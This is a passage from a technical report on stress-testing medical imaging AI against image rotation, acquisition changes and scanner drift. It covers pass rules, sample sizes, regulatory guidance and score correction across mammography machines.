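With σ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.5, five copies reduce the variation to 0.031 and 16 copies to 0.029. No number of copies brings it below 0.028. Since the flip rate is roughly proportional to the size of the changes, five copies would prevent a little under a quarter of the flips, and the next eleven would prevent very few more. Averaging also does not remove shifts that affect all copies alike. If new software raises every score by 0.03, the average also rises by 0.03, and the hospital needs to recalibrate the scores.

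Young and colleagues tried test-time augmentation on their melanoma model and found that it didn't improve the AUROC. Readers could take this to mean that averaging doesn't make the answers more stable. But the AUROC can miss a gain in stability just as it can miss flips. Suppose all healthy patients score below 0.20, and two diseased patients have two pictures each:

| Patient | Single score, picture 1 | Single score, picture 2 | Average, picture 1 | Average, picture 2 |
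|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The AUROC is 1 in all four columns. At a threshold of 0.31, both patients' answers change on the second picture when the model uses single scores, but neither changes when it uses averages. Averaging removed both flips without changing the AUROC. The melanoma result therefore doesn't show whether averaging reduced the share of lesions with unstable answers, which was 15.8 percent.

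To find out, a tester has to run the whole averaging procedure on both the original image and the altered one, then compare the two final answers. The alterations in the test should differ from those used for averaging. For the reason given above, a model that averages over four quarter turns will pass any test made of quarter turns, even if its answers change when the image is rotated by 7 degrees.

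Other measures confirm that averaging can help more than accuracy shows. Averaging over 16 altered copies of each image raised the overlap of a single FleXray network only from 0.866 to 0.870. But the number of structures it outlined that couldn't be in the picture, such as a foot bone in a chest radiograph, fell from 3.64 to 2.35 per image. The time per image rose from 15 to 288 milliseconds. An ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, outlined fewer false structures (1.43 per image) and took less time (74 milliseconds). A developer who can train several networks may therefore get more from an ensemble, but a hospital with a single finished model can only alter the images.

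Test-time augmentation also changes the model's answers on ordinary images. A patient who scores 0.32 on the original image may average 0.29 with augmentation, so the hospital has to choose the threshold again using averaged scores. A vision-language model that returns only text may not give a score to average. The alternatives are then a majority vote or, if the hidden states are accessible, the kind of steering Jung and colleagues tested.

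### Correcting the image before it reaches the model

Turning a sideways radiograph upright is simpler than training the diagnostic model to interpret it sideways, but software that does this automatically makes mistakes. In the earlier example of an archive with 500 wrongly oriented images, the orientation network would make about 700 mistakes. Each would leave an image in the wrong orientation, so automatic correction would increase the number of wrongly oriented images from 500 to about 700. At that accuracy, it helps only if more than 0.7 percent of images arrive in the wrong orientation. A safer rule is to turn an image only when the network is nearly certain, and to ask a radiographer about the rest.

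The same reasoning applies to small tilts. Software can estimate the angle of the spine and rotate the image to correct it, but if the estimates are typically off by 2 degrees and the detectors are typically tilted by only 1, most images will end up more tilted than before. Digital rotation also blurs the image and leaves empty corners, and it can't correct for a patient whose body was turned to one side.

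Corrections that redraw part of the image carry a greater risk. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 to make three cleaned versions of each of 200 hand radiographs. They instructed it to remove labels and other marks while preserving all anatomical details. The cleaned images looked realistic, but a bone age model's average error rose from 6.26 months on the originals to 30.11 months on the cleaned versions, mostly because its age estimates were too high.

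The generator had altered the hands as well as the labels. In some images it had fused the growth plates, the strips of cartilage near the ends of a child's bones that close as the skeleton matures. Matsuoka and colleagues tried correcting the age estimates with a linear formula, but the average error was still 19.55 months. The model also estimated different ages for the three versions of the same radiograph, with an average standard deviation of 8.8 months, so the cleaning itself added instability. The researchers had let the generator edit the whole image and relied on the written request to protect the bones. Covering each label with a plain rectangle avoids the problem, and subtracting the new image from the original confirms that nothing else has changed.

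Butoi and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an image generator to make their computed radiographs look more realistic. On unusual views, it sometimes replaced the anatomy with something like a frontal chest. They ran an outlining network on each image before and after the edit and discarded the roughly 4 percent of edited images whose overlap with the known outlines had dropped unusually far. That check can catch gross changes, but a fused growth plate might hardly alter the outline of a finger, so a hospital would also need to compare the diagnostic model's answers before and after the edit.

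Quality control determines whether an image should be used, without changing it. Young and colleagues suggest that software should first check focus, lighting, artifacts and similarity to the training images, then prompt the user to take a new picture or refer the case to a doctor if necessary. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of checks that combines conventional image processing with AI. The team developed and tested it with data from 39 centres in seven countries. This variety is valuable because quality checks can also fail on images from unfamiliar equipment.

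It is better to reject images based on how their flaws affect the model than on textbook criteria for image quality. If the stress test shows stable answers up to a tilt of 8 degrees, the check can accept a tilt of 6 degrees, even though a radiographer would call it poor. A check based on textbook criteria would reject most everyday chest radiographs, because most miss at least one criterion. It would also reject more images of the sickest patients, who can't stand straight or hold a deep breath.

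### Flagging patients whose answers may be unreliable

Some answers will remain unstable, and it would help to know which patients they concern. So far, the model's own output has not identified these patients well. Young and colleagues trained versions of their melanoma model that could decline to answer, but these avoided errors no better than ordinary versions whose least confident answers were set aside. Model A's confidence in melanoma was also about as high for two kinds of keratosis as for real melanomas, although its training included no keratoses.

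Shu and colleagues instead measure how far the network's internal description of a radiograph moves when the picture turns. RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs, converts each image into a list of 768 numbers, z. The method rotates the image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and adds up the distances from the original description:

score = Σ ‖z(rotated) − z(original)‖

This measure doesn't require a diagnosis, so a hospital can calculate it for every new patient. The researchers divided 42,918 test radiographs into four roughly equal groups, from most stable to most sensitive, and tested three models on four findings in each group.

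The share of cases detected was lower in the least stable group. For a collapsed lung, the model built on RAD-DINO detected 83 percent of cases in the most stable group and 54 percent in the least stable one, yet the least stable group had a higher AUROC (0.89 versus 0.84) and higher average confidence (0.90 versus 0.77). Shu and colleagues call the predictions in this group overconfident and unstable. They propose accepting the answers in the two most stable groups automatically and sending those in the least stable group to a doctor.

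Their own figures don't support that plan for fluid around the lungs. They report the average confidence separately for patients with and without the finding and for everyone together, and from these three numbers one can calculate how common the finding was. This gives the following picture for the RAD-DINO model, with calculated values rounded:

| | Third group | Most sensitive group |
|---|---|---|
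| Patients with fluid (calculated) | 22% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 61% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 images (calculated) | 46 | 25 |
| Wrong answers of either kind (calculated) | 18% | 6% |

The model misses a larger share of the cases in the most sensitive group, but cases there are so rare that a doctor reviewing the group would find about half as many missed cases per 1,000 images as in the third group. About 94 percent of the model's answers in the most sensitive group are correct and its average confidence is 0.91, so it isn't overconfident overall, although it is too confident about the patients who do have fluid. In the steadiest group, about a third of the patients have fluid and 45 percent of the model's positive answers are false alarms, so accepting those answers without review would be unwise.

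One likely explanation is that the most sensitive group contains healthier people, who were on average 11 years younger than those in the steadiest group. If the model gives all of them lower scores, a fixed threshold of 0.5 will miss more of the few who are ill, even though the model still ranks them well. The gap in sensitivity remained when Shu and colleagues adjusted the groups to have equal shares of diseased patients, as would be expected, because sensitivity counts only diseased patients. Lowering the threshold for this group, an option the researchers mention, fits the evidence better than a general warning about the model's answers for these patients.

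The method also measures only movement. In their tissue study, Chen and colleagues found that movement predicted flips poorly, while distance from the decision boundary predicted them well. A flag for unstable answers should therefore compare the diagnostic model's own scores with the threshold. Test-time augmentation already produces these scores. The patient in the earlier example should be flagged, because the scores on the first radiograph ranged from 0.28 to 0.35, on both sides of the 0.31 threshold. Scores ranging from 0.70 to 0.90 vary nearly three times as much, but they all give the same answer.

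Such a flag can't detect when a model is consistently wrong, and it is useful only if someone acts on it. If it marks 8 percent of 500 radiographs a day, a doctor has 40 more images to read or repeat. The hospital can reduce that number by rotating the images by smaller angles, but then it will miss more of the patients for whom the model's answer would change on a second image.

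## Setting a pass mark and reporting the test

Even after developers make a model more robust, some of its answers will still change when an image is rotated or acquired differently. Testers have to decide whether few enough answers change for the model to pass. They need a written limit, enough patients to check the model against it, and a report that explains how they decided.

### Writing the rule before the test

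The plan should specify the model version, the threshold, the transformations and their ranges, the measure, the largest acceptable harm, and what happens if the model fails. Testers who settle these points after testing can usually find a version of the test that the model passes. Suppose a model's true loss is exactly at the limit, so that each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If a tester tries ten independent versions of the test and reports the best result, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

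Requiring a pass on every transformation can make a good model likely to fail. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 percent chance of passing them all. The list of required transformations should therefore be short and stay within the everyday range, and the sample should be large.

The measured loss alone shouldn't decide the result, because it could be low by luck. A safer rule is to pass the model only if the upper confidence bound is below the limit M. With n diseased patients, of whom b lose a positive answer and c gain one, the rule is

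(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n} < M

In the earlier example, where 15 of 200 diseased patients lost a positive answer and five gained one, the upper bound on the loss is 8.6 percentage points. With a limit of 6 points, that model would not pass, but it hasn't clearly failed either, because the true loss could be as low as 1.4 points. Testing more patients would settle whether the loss is within the limit. The plan has to fix the number of patients in advance, because testers who keep adding patients until the model passes give it extra chances to pass by luck.

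The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a similar rule for predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer gets planned updates authorised together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of a company that retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity has to stay within a set margin of the original's. The example gives this margin only as "z%", so companies have to propose and defend their own number. If an update misses its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. FDA allows a new test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable, but a buyer should ask to see the failed run as well.

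### Counting missed disease and false alarms separately

For example, two models might be tested on tilted images of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. Tilting makes model A lose one true positive and add 38 false alarms, while model B loses ten true positives and adds ten false alarms. If no other results change, A's flip rate is 3.9 percent and B's is 2.0 percent, so B looks about twice as stable even though tilting makes it miss ten times as many additional diseased patients.

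One way to combine the two harms is to convert false alarms into missed cases, using the number of false alarms the hospital already accepts for each case it finds. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the threshold is 5 percent, the hospital treats one missed case as about as bad as 19 false alarms (0.95 / 0.05). Model A's harm is then equivalent to 1 + 38/19 = 3 missed cases, and Model B's to 10 + 10/19 ≈ 10.5.

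A figure that combines sensitivity and specificity is useful for comparing models but shouldn't replace separate limits on each. If a software update lowers all of a model's output scores, the model will miss more disease but raise fewer false alarms, and the drop in false alarms can hide the missed disease in the combined figure. FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that better sensitivity doesn't come with an unacceptable loss of specificity.

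### How the limit depends on the model's job

In triage, the model moves suspicious images to the front of the queue and a doctor still reads them all, so a lost positive means a delay. When the model is a second reader, a doctor reads the same images, so a lost positive matters mainly when the doctor misses the disease too. In unsupervised reading, nobody checks the model's answer. Some products sold for triage remove "normal" images from the queue altogether. The model reads those images unsupervised, so it should meet the stricter limit.

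Suppose again that 50 of every 1,000 patients are diseased and that the hospital accepts at most 0.5 extra missed cases per 1,000. A model that reads images without a doctor may then lose 0.5/50, or 1 percentage point, of sensitivity. If a doctor also reads every image and misses one case in ten, only five patients depend on the model, which would allow a loss of 10 points. But the cases doctors miss are often hard, and tilt may make the model more likely to miss them as well. If the model's loss of sensitivity is twice as large on these cases as on all diseased patients, the limit falls to 5 points.

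These limits illustrate the reasoning and don't come from any standard:

| Use | Largest loss of sensitivity | Result per 1,000 patients | Largest loss of specificity | Result per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, every image still read | 10 points | 5 late readings | 5 points | 48 more images at the front of the queue |
| Second reader | 5 points | 0.5 missed cases | 3 points | 29 more images for a doctor to check again |
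| Unsupervised reading | 1 point | 0.5 missed cases | 1 point | 10 more patients called back |

For a collapsed lung, where an hour can matter, the triage limit should be much tighter.

FDA staff have begun to sort risk in a similar way for devices built on generative AI, which would include vision-language models. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August that grades a device by how much it does on its own and how serious the result of a wrong answer would be, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

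### How many patients the test needs

The earlier calculation for rare tilts in an archive works for flips too. If no answer changes in n patients, the highest flip rate p still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no answers change in a test of 300 patients, the upper bound on the rate of changed answers is 1 percent. One changed answer raises the bound to 1.6 percent, and three raise it to 2.6 percent. Making ten tilted copies of each image doesn't help much, because the 3,000 comparisons still come from only 300 patients.

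The bound on lost sensitivity is far weaker because only patients with the disease count towards it. If 1% of screening patients have the disease, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and about one in twenty samples of that size will contain none.

| Diseased patients, none of whom lost a positive answer | Highest loss still possible | Screening patients needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
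| 3 | 63% | 300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6,000 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |

Even if a model kept every answer in a screening sample of 300, we couldn't rule out that tilting makes it lose half of all cancers. It is more practical to collect diseased and healthy patients separately, say 300 of each, and then weight the results by the hospital's own disease rate. The diseased patients should be consecutive cases, not textbook examples, whose answers rarely flip. The report should also give the number of diseased patients who had a positive answer before tilting, because only they can lose it.

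Most models will have some flips, and the sample then has to be larger. Let p_b and p_c be the expected shares of diseased patients who lose and gain a positive answer, and d = p_b − p_c the expected loss. For a 90 percent chance of passing, the test needs about

n = 8.56 × (p_b + p_c − d²) / (M − d)²

If 3 percent of diseased patients lose a positive answer and 2 percent gain one, the test needs 267 diseased patients for a limit of 5 points, about 1,070 for 3 points, and about 4,270 for 2 points. The model could not pass the 1-point limit for unsupervised use, because its true loss is already 1 point. Even if 2.5 percent lost a positive answer and 2.5 percent gained one, testing against the 1-point limit would take about 4,300 diseased patients. Few hospitals have that many with a reliable diagnosis, so there is good reason to be sceptical of claims that a small local test has shown a model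 to be safe without a doctor.

### What regulators and checklists ask for

FDA's advice on getting AI devices authorised, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

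In the draft, FDA recommends setting performance criteria in advance, giving a confidence interval for every estimate, and reporting results for each operating point. It also recommends that manufacturers break performance down by the equipment that collected the data. They are asked to describe the imaging and reconstruction protocols too, along with conditions such as whether the patient was standing or in intensive care. FDA suggests data from at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of a suitable test set. It warns that if every diseased patient was imaged on the same machine, a model can learn to recognise that machine.

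Results broken down by machine compare different patients, though, so they can look good even if the same patient would get different answers on two machines. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* reports another recommendation that comes closer to a stress test: validation should include repeatability and reproducibility where feasible, using phantoms, simulated data or clinical data.

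FDA's advice on change control plans is final, but it is still a set of recommendations. FDA reissued it in 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. In the 2024 edition, FDA lists acquisition protocols as an example of a subgroup that may need its own evaluation. It also asks how test data will stay relevant as acquisition technology changes, and how companies will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse.

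Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. These could well include a crooked detector or a new scanner, though the articles don't mention either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the revised dates for the high-risk duties. The later date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

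Those device rules, Regulation 2017/745, already apply. Annex I requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and diagnostic devices to be accurate and stable enough for their purpose. Manufacturers of software used on phones and tablets must also consider changes in surrounding light, which matters for an app that photographs moles.

Checklists specify what researchers should report but don't set a standard that the model must meet. The 2024 version of CLAIM, the main checklist for imaging AI, has items for the image acquisition protocol and for robustness or sensitivity analysis. CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials, covers how researchers acquired the input data and handled poor-quality images. TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models in general, includes differences in performance between groups such as hospitals.

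| Text | Status in October 2026 | Names acquisition variation? | Names rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, AI-enabled device software | Draft, not binding | Yes: equipment, imaging and reconstruction protocols | Not in its sections on data, risk and labelling |
| FDA, change control plans | Final, not binding | Yes: acquisition devices and protocols | Not in its advice on performance testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force; high-risk duties start later | No, robustness in general | No |
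| EU device rules, Annex I | Binding and in use | Only surrounding light, for mobile software | No |
| CLAIM | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it | Yes: the acquisition protocol | Not in its items |
| CONSORT-AI | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it | Partly: how researchers acquired the input data | Not in its items |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it | Only differences between groups such as hospitals | Not in its items |

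A manufacturer could therefore follow all of this advice without testing on tilted images, so a buyer who wants to know how tilt affects the system has to ask.

### Should regulators require a fixed test?

A regulator could instead publish a list of transformations, with a pass mark for each, and require every imaging model to meet it. Buyers could then compare products directly. At present, "robust to rotation" may refer to rotations of 2 degrees for one developer and quarter turns for another.

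The main objection is that developers would train for the list. A model can handle the listed alterations and fail on others, like the bone age model that handled half turns but not inversion, so a certificate based on a known list could give false confidence. But training for the test is harmful only if the test leaves out something that matters. If the list includes tilts of up to 5 degrees and every developer makes models that handle them, patients benefit. To cover the gaps, an independent tester could add alterations that the developer doesn't know in advance and change them each round.

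A fixed range will also be wrong for many sites. Five degrees may be too lenient for portable machines on a ward, and a low-dose test is irrelevant to a clinic that never uses low doses. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two trade associations objected to a one-size-fits-all approach in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices and wanted it to address simpler systems. Their comments were about the whole draft, not rotation tests. A regulator could meet the objection by specifying the method instead of the range, requiring each manufacturer to measure the range at typical sites, publish it and test across it.

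Lists of test changes also go out of date. The American College of Radiology (ACR) asked FDA to cover AI image reconstruction, which a list of tilts and brightness changes would miss. According to Mondaq, the FDA discussion paper assumes that nobody can test every possible input to generative AI. It explores assessing devices more the way hospitals assess doctors, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safety and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical use. A stress test would fit the first stage.

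Cost is a weaker objection to testing on altered images than to testing on new scans. Running 1,000 images in 20 versions each takes about 33 minutes at a tenth of a second per image. Most of the expense comes from finding hundreds of diseased patients with a reliable diagnosis and having radiologists check that the alterations preserve it. Two radiologists who each read 400 images at a minute per image need about 13 hours in total. Repeat scans and phantom work cost far more, and a small company might struggle to pay for them. The requirement could grow with the risk, so that only products used without supervision need the most expensive evidence.

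The best compromise is probably a short list of image changes that every product must report on, plus test ranges that each manufacturer justifies for its own market. The shared list allows products to be compared, and the manufacturer's ranges cover what it leaves out. The pass mark should depend on how the product is used, since a single number would be too strict for triage or too lenient for unsupervised reading.

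### A one-page report

Santomartino and colleagues summarised their bone age test on a model card, a short standard form with fields for the intended use, input, decision threshold, degree of automation and limitations. A stress test report can use the same fields and add the rule and the counts. **Everything in the example below is invented, including the model, the hospitals and the results.**

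| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and version | LungSecond 2.1, software build 418 |
| Use | Second reader for pneumonia on adult chest radiographs; a doctor reads every image |
| Threshold | 0.40, the same for all images |
| Plan fixed on | 3 March 2026, before any altered image was run |
| Patients | 500 with pneumonia and 500 without, consecutive cases, one image each, from three hospitals |
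| Results on originals | Sensitivity 84.0% (420 of 500), specificity 88.0% (440 of 500) |
| Ranges | 5th to 95th percentile of 2,000 archived images from the same hospitals; one random setting per image |
| Label check | Two radiologists, 200 originals and 200 altered copies; no more disagreement than between repeat readings |
| Pass rule | Upper 95% bound below 5 points for lost sensitivity and below 3 points for lost specificity, under all three transformations |
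| Tilt, up to ±5° | Sensitivity: 12 lost, 7 gained, loss 1.0 (bound 2.4). Specificity: 14 new false alarms, 9 cleared, loss 1.0 (bound 2.6). **Pass** |
| Brightness, × 0.7 to 1.3 | Sensitivity: 9 lost, 8 gained, loss 0.2 (bound 1.6). Specificity: 11 new, 10 cleared, loss 0.2 (bound 1.7). **Pass** |
| Low dose, noise added to the raw image | Sensitivity: 29 lost, 8 gained, loss 4.2 (bound 6.2). Specificity: 10 new, 13 cleared, gain 0.6 (bound on loss 1.0). **Not passed** |
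| Flip rates, diseased / healthy | Tilt 3.8% / 4.6%; brightness 3.4% / 4.2%; low dose 7.4% / 4.6% |
| Real repeat radiographs | 11 of 120 patients got a different answer (9%, interval 5 to 16%); reported without a limit |
| Reruns of unchanged images | No differences in 1,000 |
| Not tested | Patient rotation, shallow breaths, other manufacturers' detectors, children |
| Decision | Do not release. Retrain with simulated low-dose images, then test on new patients under the same rule |
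| Earlier failed runs | None |
| Responsible | Names of the tester, the radiologists and the person who signed the decision |

The low-dose result shows why the rule uses the bound. The measured loss of 4.2 points is under the limit of 5, but with 500 diseased patients the true loss could be as high as 6.2 points. The overall flip rates, 6.0 percent for low dose and 4.2 percent for tilt, would have made the problem look smaller. Among patients with pneumonia, 21 more lost a positive answer than gained one on the low-dose images, compared with five more on the tilted images.

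## What happens as scanners change and more hospitals use the model

A stress test result applies to one version of a model and the machines that produced the test images. Hospitals later replace scanners, manufacturers update the processing software, and new hospitals buy the model. Each can cause an acquisition shift, a lasting change in how a site's images look. The model stays the same, but its threshold may no longer suit its scores. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where services image thousands of similar women on a few makes of machine.

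### One threshold on four makes of mammography machine

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a standard convolutional network to detect breast cancer, using 12,285 cases from a UK collection. They chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity for women imaged with Hologic machines, then kept it for three other makes of machine. In the table, Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and the last column shows the result of a correction explained below.

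| Machine | Country | Women | Images with cancer | Index, fixed threshold | Index, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (reference) | UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | – | – |
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The AUROC held on all three new makes, so the network still tended to rank women with cancer above women without it. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed on each one. On the Giotto machines the two added up to 129.5 percent, so at least one of them was below 65 percent. The corrected index of 0.651 means they added up to 165.1 percent, or about 83 percent each if they were equal.

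On the Siemens and GE machines, the index barely changed, and the correction lowered it slightly. The threshold was still off target, but this may not show in the index because a gain in sensitivity can offset a loss in specificity. For example, the index is 0.64 when sensitivity is 92 percent and specificity is 72 percent, and also when both are 82 percent. A service that planned for a specificity of 82 percent but got 72 percent would recall 56 percent more healthy women.

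The Giotto images were the only ones from Hungary, so the women and the radiographers' habits differed as well as the machine. The machine may therefore not be the only cause of the large drop.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated changes over time by sampling 250 or more women a week from these collections. In one simulation a new scanner gradually replaced the old one, and in another the two ran side by side. In both, the gap between sensitivity and specificity widened as more women were scanned on the new machine. In a third simulation, a software update sharpened the Hologic images, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately.

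Updates can do more than sharpen images, but a real update has had a similar effect. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, cite a study in which an AI system began to recall about four times as many women after an upgrade to the image processing. The change in sharpness was hardly visible. Recalls returned to normal after the researchers reset the threshold.

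### Matching scores by rank

Roschewitz and colleagues correct the drift by replacing each new score with the reference score of equal rank. Let F_new(s) be the share of scores from the new machine that are at or below s, and F_ref(s) the same share for the reference machine. The corrected score is

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

Take ten women from each machine and put their scores in order:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
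|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference machine | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| New machine | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.31, three women are positive on the reference machine and five on the new one. The woman who scored 0.36 on the new machine ranks sixth from the lowest, so her corrected score is the sixth-lowest reference score, 0.20, and her result changes to negative. After correction, three of the ten women on the new machine are positive. A later patient's score of 0.475 is halfway between the seventh- and eighth-lowest new scores, so her corrected score is 0.295, halfway between the corresponding reference scores.

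The calculation doesn't require diagnoses, which is a great advantage in screening, where biopsy results arrive long after the images. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC or help if the new machine has made the ranking worse.

For yes-or-no answers, moving the new machine's threshold to about 0.49 would have the same effect. Correcting the scores also preserves their meaning as probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the average gap between the predicted and actual rates of disease was 0.13 on the reference images, 0.29 on images from a new scanner, and 0.14 after correction.

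A sample of 250 women from the new machine was enough to restore the balance in this experiment, because the threshold made roughly a fifth of the images positive and plenty of scores fell near it. A service that recalls 4 percent of women would have to set its threshold using about ten of the 250. By chance alone, its recall rate could then end up anywhere from about 2 to 7 percent, so it should wait for a larger sample.

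The correction also lags behind updates. In the simulations, it used scores from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after an update it was still based on scores from the old images. Women screened that week would get uncorrected results unless someone knew about the update and held the results back.

### When disease becomes more or less common

Rank matching assumes that the share of diseased patients stays about the same. Suppose a hospital keeps its scanner but starts taking patients from a specialist clinic, and the share with the disease rises from 10 to 30 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, the model used to call 17 percent of patients positive and should now call 31 percent positive. Rank matching lowers the scores until only 17 percent are positive. Even if all of those patients had the disease, the model would find only 17 of every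 30 diseased patients, or 57 percent.

If the disease becomes rarer, the method raises scores and produces false alarms. In the mammography collections, the share of images with cancer ranged only from 1.8 to 2.5 percent, a difference that would move the share of positives by about half a percentage point.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the new disease rate is known, they suggest resampling the reference set to match it. If nobody knows why the scores changed, they advise against automatic correction. They also suggest waiting a few days before correcting the scores, so that people can look for other causes. An automatic correction changes how an authorised device behaves, so the manufacturer would need to agree it with the regulator, for instance in a change control plan.

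The researchers' affiliations include Kheiron Medical Technologies, which has an interest in the result. The company makes Mia, a product that decides whether a woman should be recalled, as *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes. For the study, the researchers trained a simple network. They published the scores and code, so others can check the calculation, but the images from the four screening collections are not public.

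### Drift in working hospitals

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a live service. The researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 women at 12 London sites without letting its results affect care. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in an earlier test on stored images. But the system would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent.

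The researchers had set the threshold on images from about 2016 and used it in 2023. After about two weeks they raised it, and the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 percent. Google Research is the study's first listed affiliation, so the developer was reporting a fault in its own threshold.

Equipment changes have also made models outside mammography fail outright. The Mayo Clinic uses a model that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain on CT. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that its failures rose through much of 2024, after the hospital began using photon-counting CT scanners, which use a new type of detector. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem.

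The yearly review compared the scans that failed with those that worked and found that the failures were caused by large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced. The program ran for over an hour on some scans before stopping. Specialists then had to outline the arteries by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44 minutes. The team stopped sending the model any image larger than 512 by 512 pixels or any slice thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began work on a new model. Crashes like these are easier to notice than a shifted score, which looks like any other score.

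*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a study of ultrasound scans that measure the stiffness of breast lumps, found that some models performed well with new imaging software while others performed poorly. A hospital can't infer from these results how an update will affect its own model.

### How many products, and how many patients

FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI grew by 29 percent in about 14 months, from 1,247 entries in July 2025 (FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*) to 1,614 in September 2026 (Laurent, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 2026). Laurent counted the entries in the downloadable version on 5 September, a day after FDA updated the list (FDA, *CDRH New*). Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the entries, or roughly 1,230 products (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical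 Devices List*, 2026).

FDA cautions that the list isn't comprehensive. The agency regulates only some of the AI that hospitals use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out. A product on the list might be used in hundreds of hospitals or in none.

Studies of individual programmes give a better idea of actual use. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists at 12 German screening sites used AI for 260,739 women between July 2021 and February 2023. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and their recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

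### Do errors grow faster than scans?

If a fragile model's error rate stays fixed, wider use harms more people without making the model more fragile. Suppose a service screens one million women, of whom 8,000 have cancer and 992,000 don't. If an acquisition shift lowers the model's specificity by two percentage points, there will be 19,840 more false alarms. In a service that screens 100,000 women with the same cancer rate, there would be 1,984 more. The larger service harms ten times as many women because it screens ten times as many, and the risk to each woman is the same.

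Harm grows faster than the number of scans only if something else changes as the model spreads. For example, one update might reach many hospitals at once. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 5 percent chance per year of an update that disturbs the model, and each disturbed model causes 50 extra women to be recalled a week. On average, five hospitals a year would be affected, whether the updates are separate or shared.

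The worst years are very different, though. If the hospitals update separately, more than ten of them will be in trouble in only about one year in 100. If they all install the same update together, none will be in trouble in 95 years out of 100, but in the other five all 100 hospitals will recall too many women, a total of 5,000 extra a week. If the clinics can absorb 500 extra recalls a week, separate failures will seldom overwhelm them, but a shared failure will send them ten times that many, and women with cancer will wait longer because of the false alarms.

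Mackenzie and colleagues' audit suggests that many British hospitals use the same types of mammography system. Of the 498 systems whose settings they collected, 281 were one of two Hologic models. Seven software versions were in use across systems of one model, and four across systems of the other. In a longer record of 26 Hologic systems, between two and six versions were in use at any one time. New versions therefore seem to reach hospitals in stages, so the first hospitals to receive one could warn the rest of any problems.

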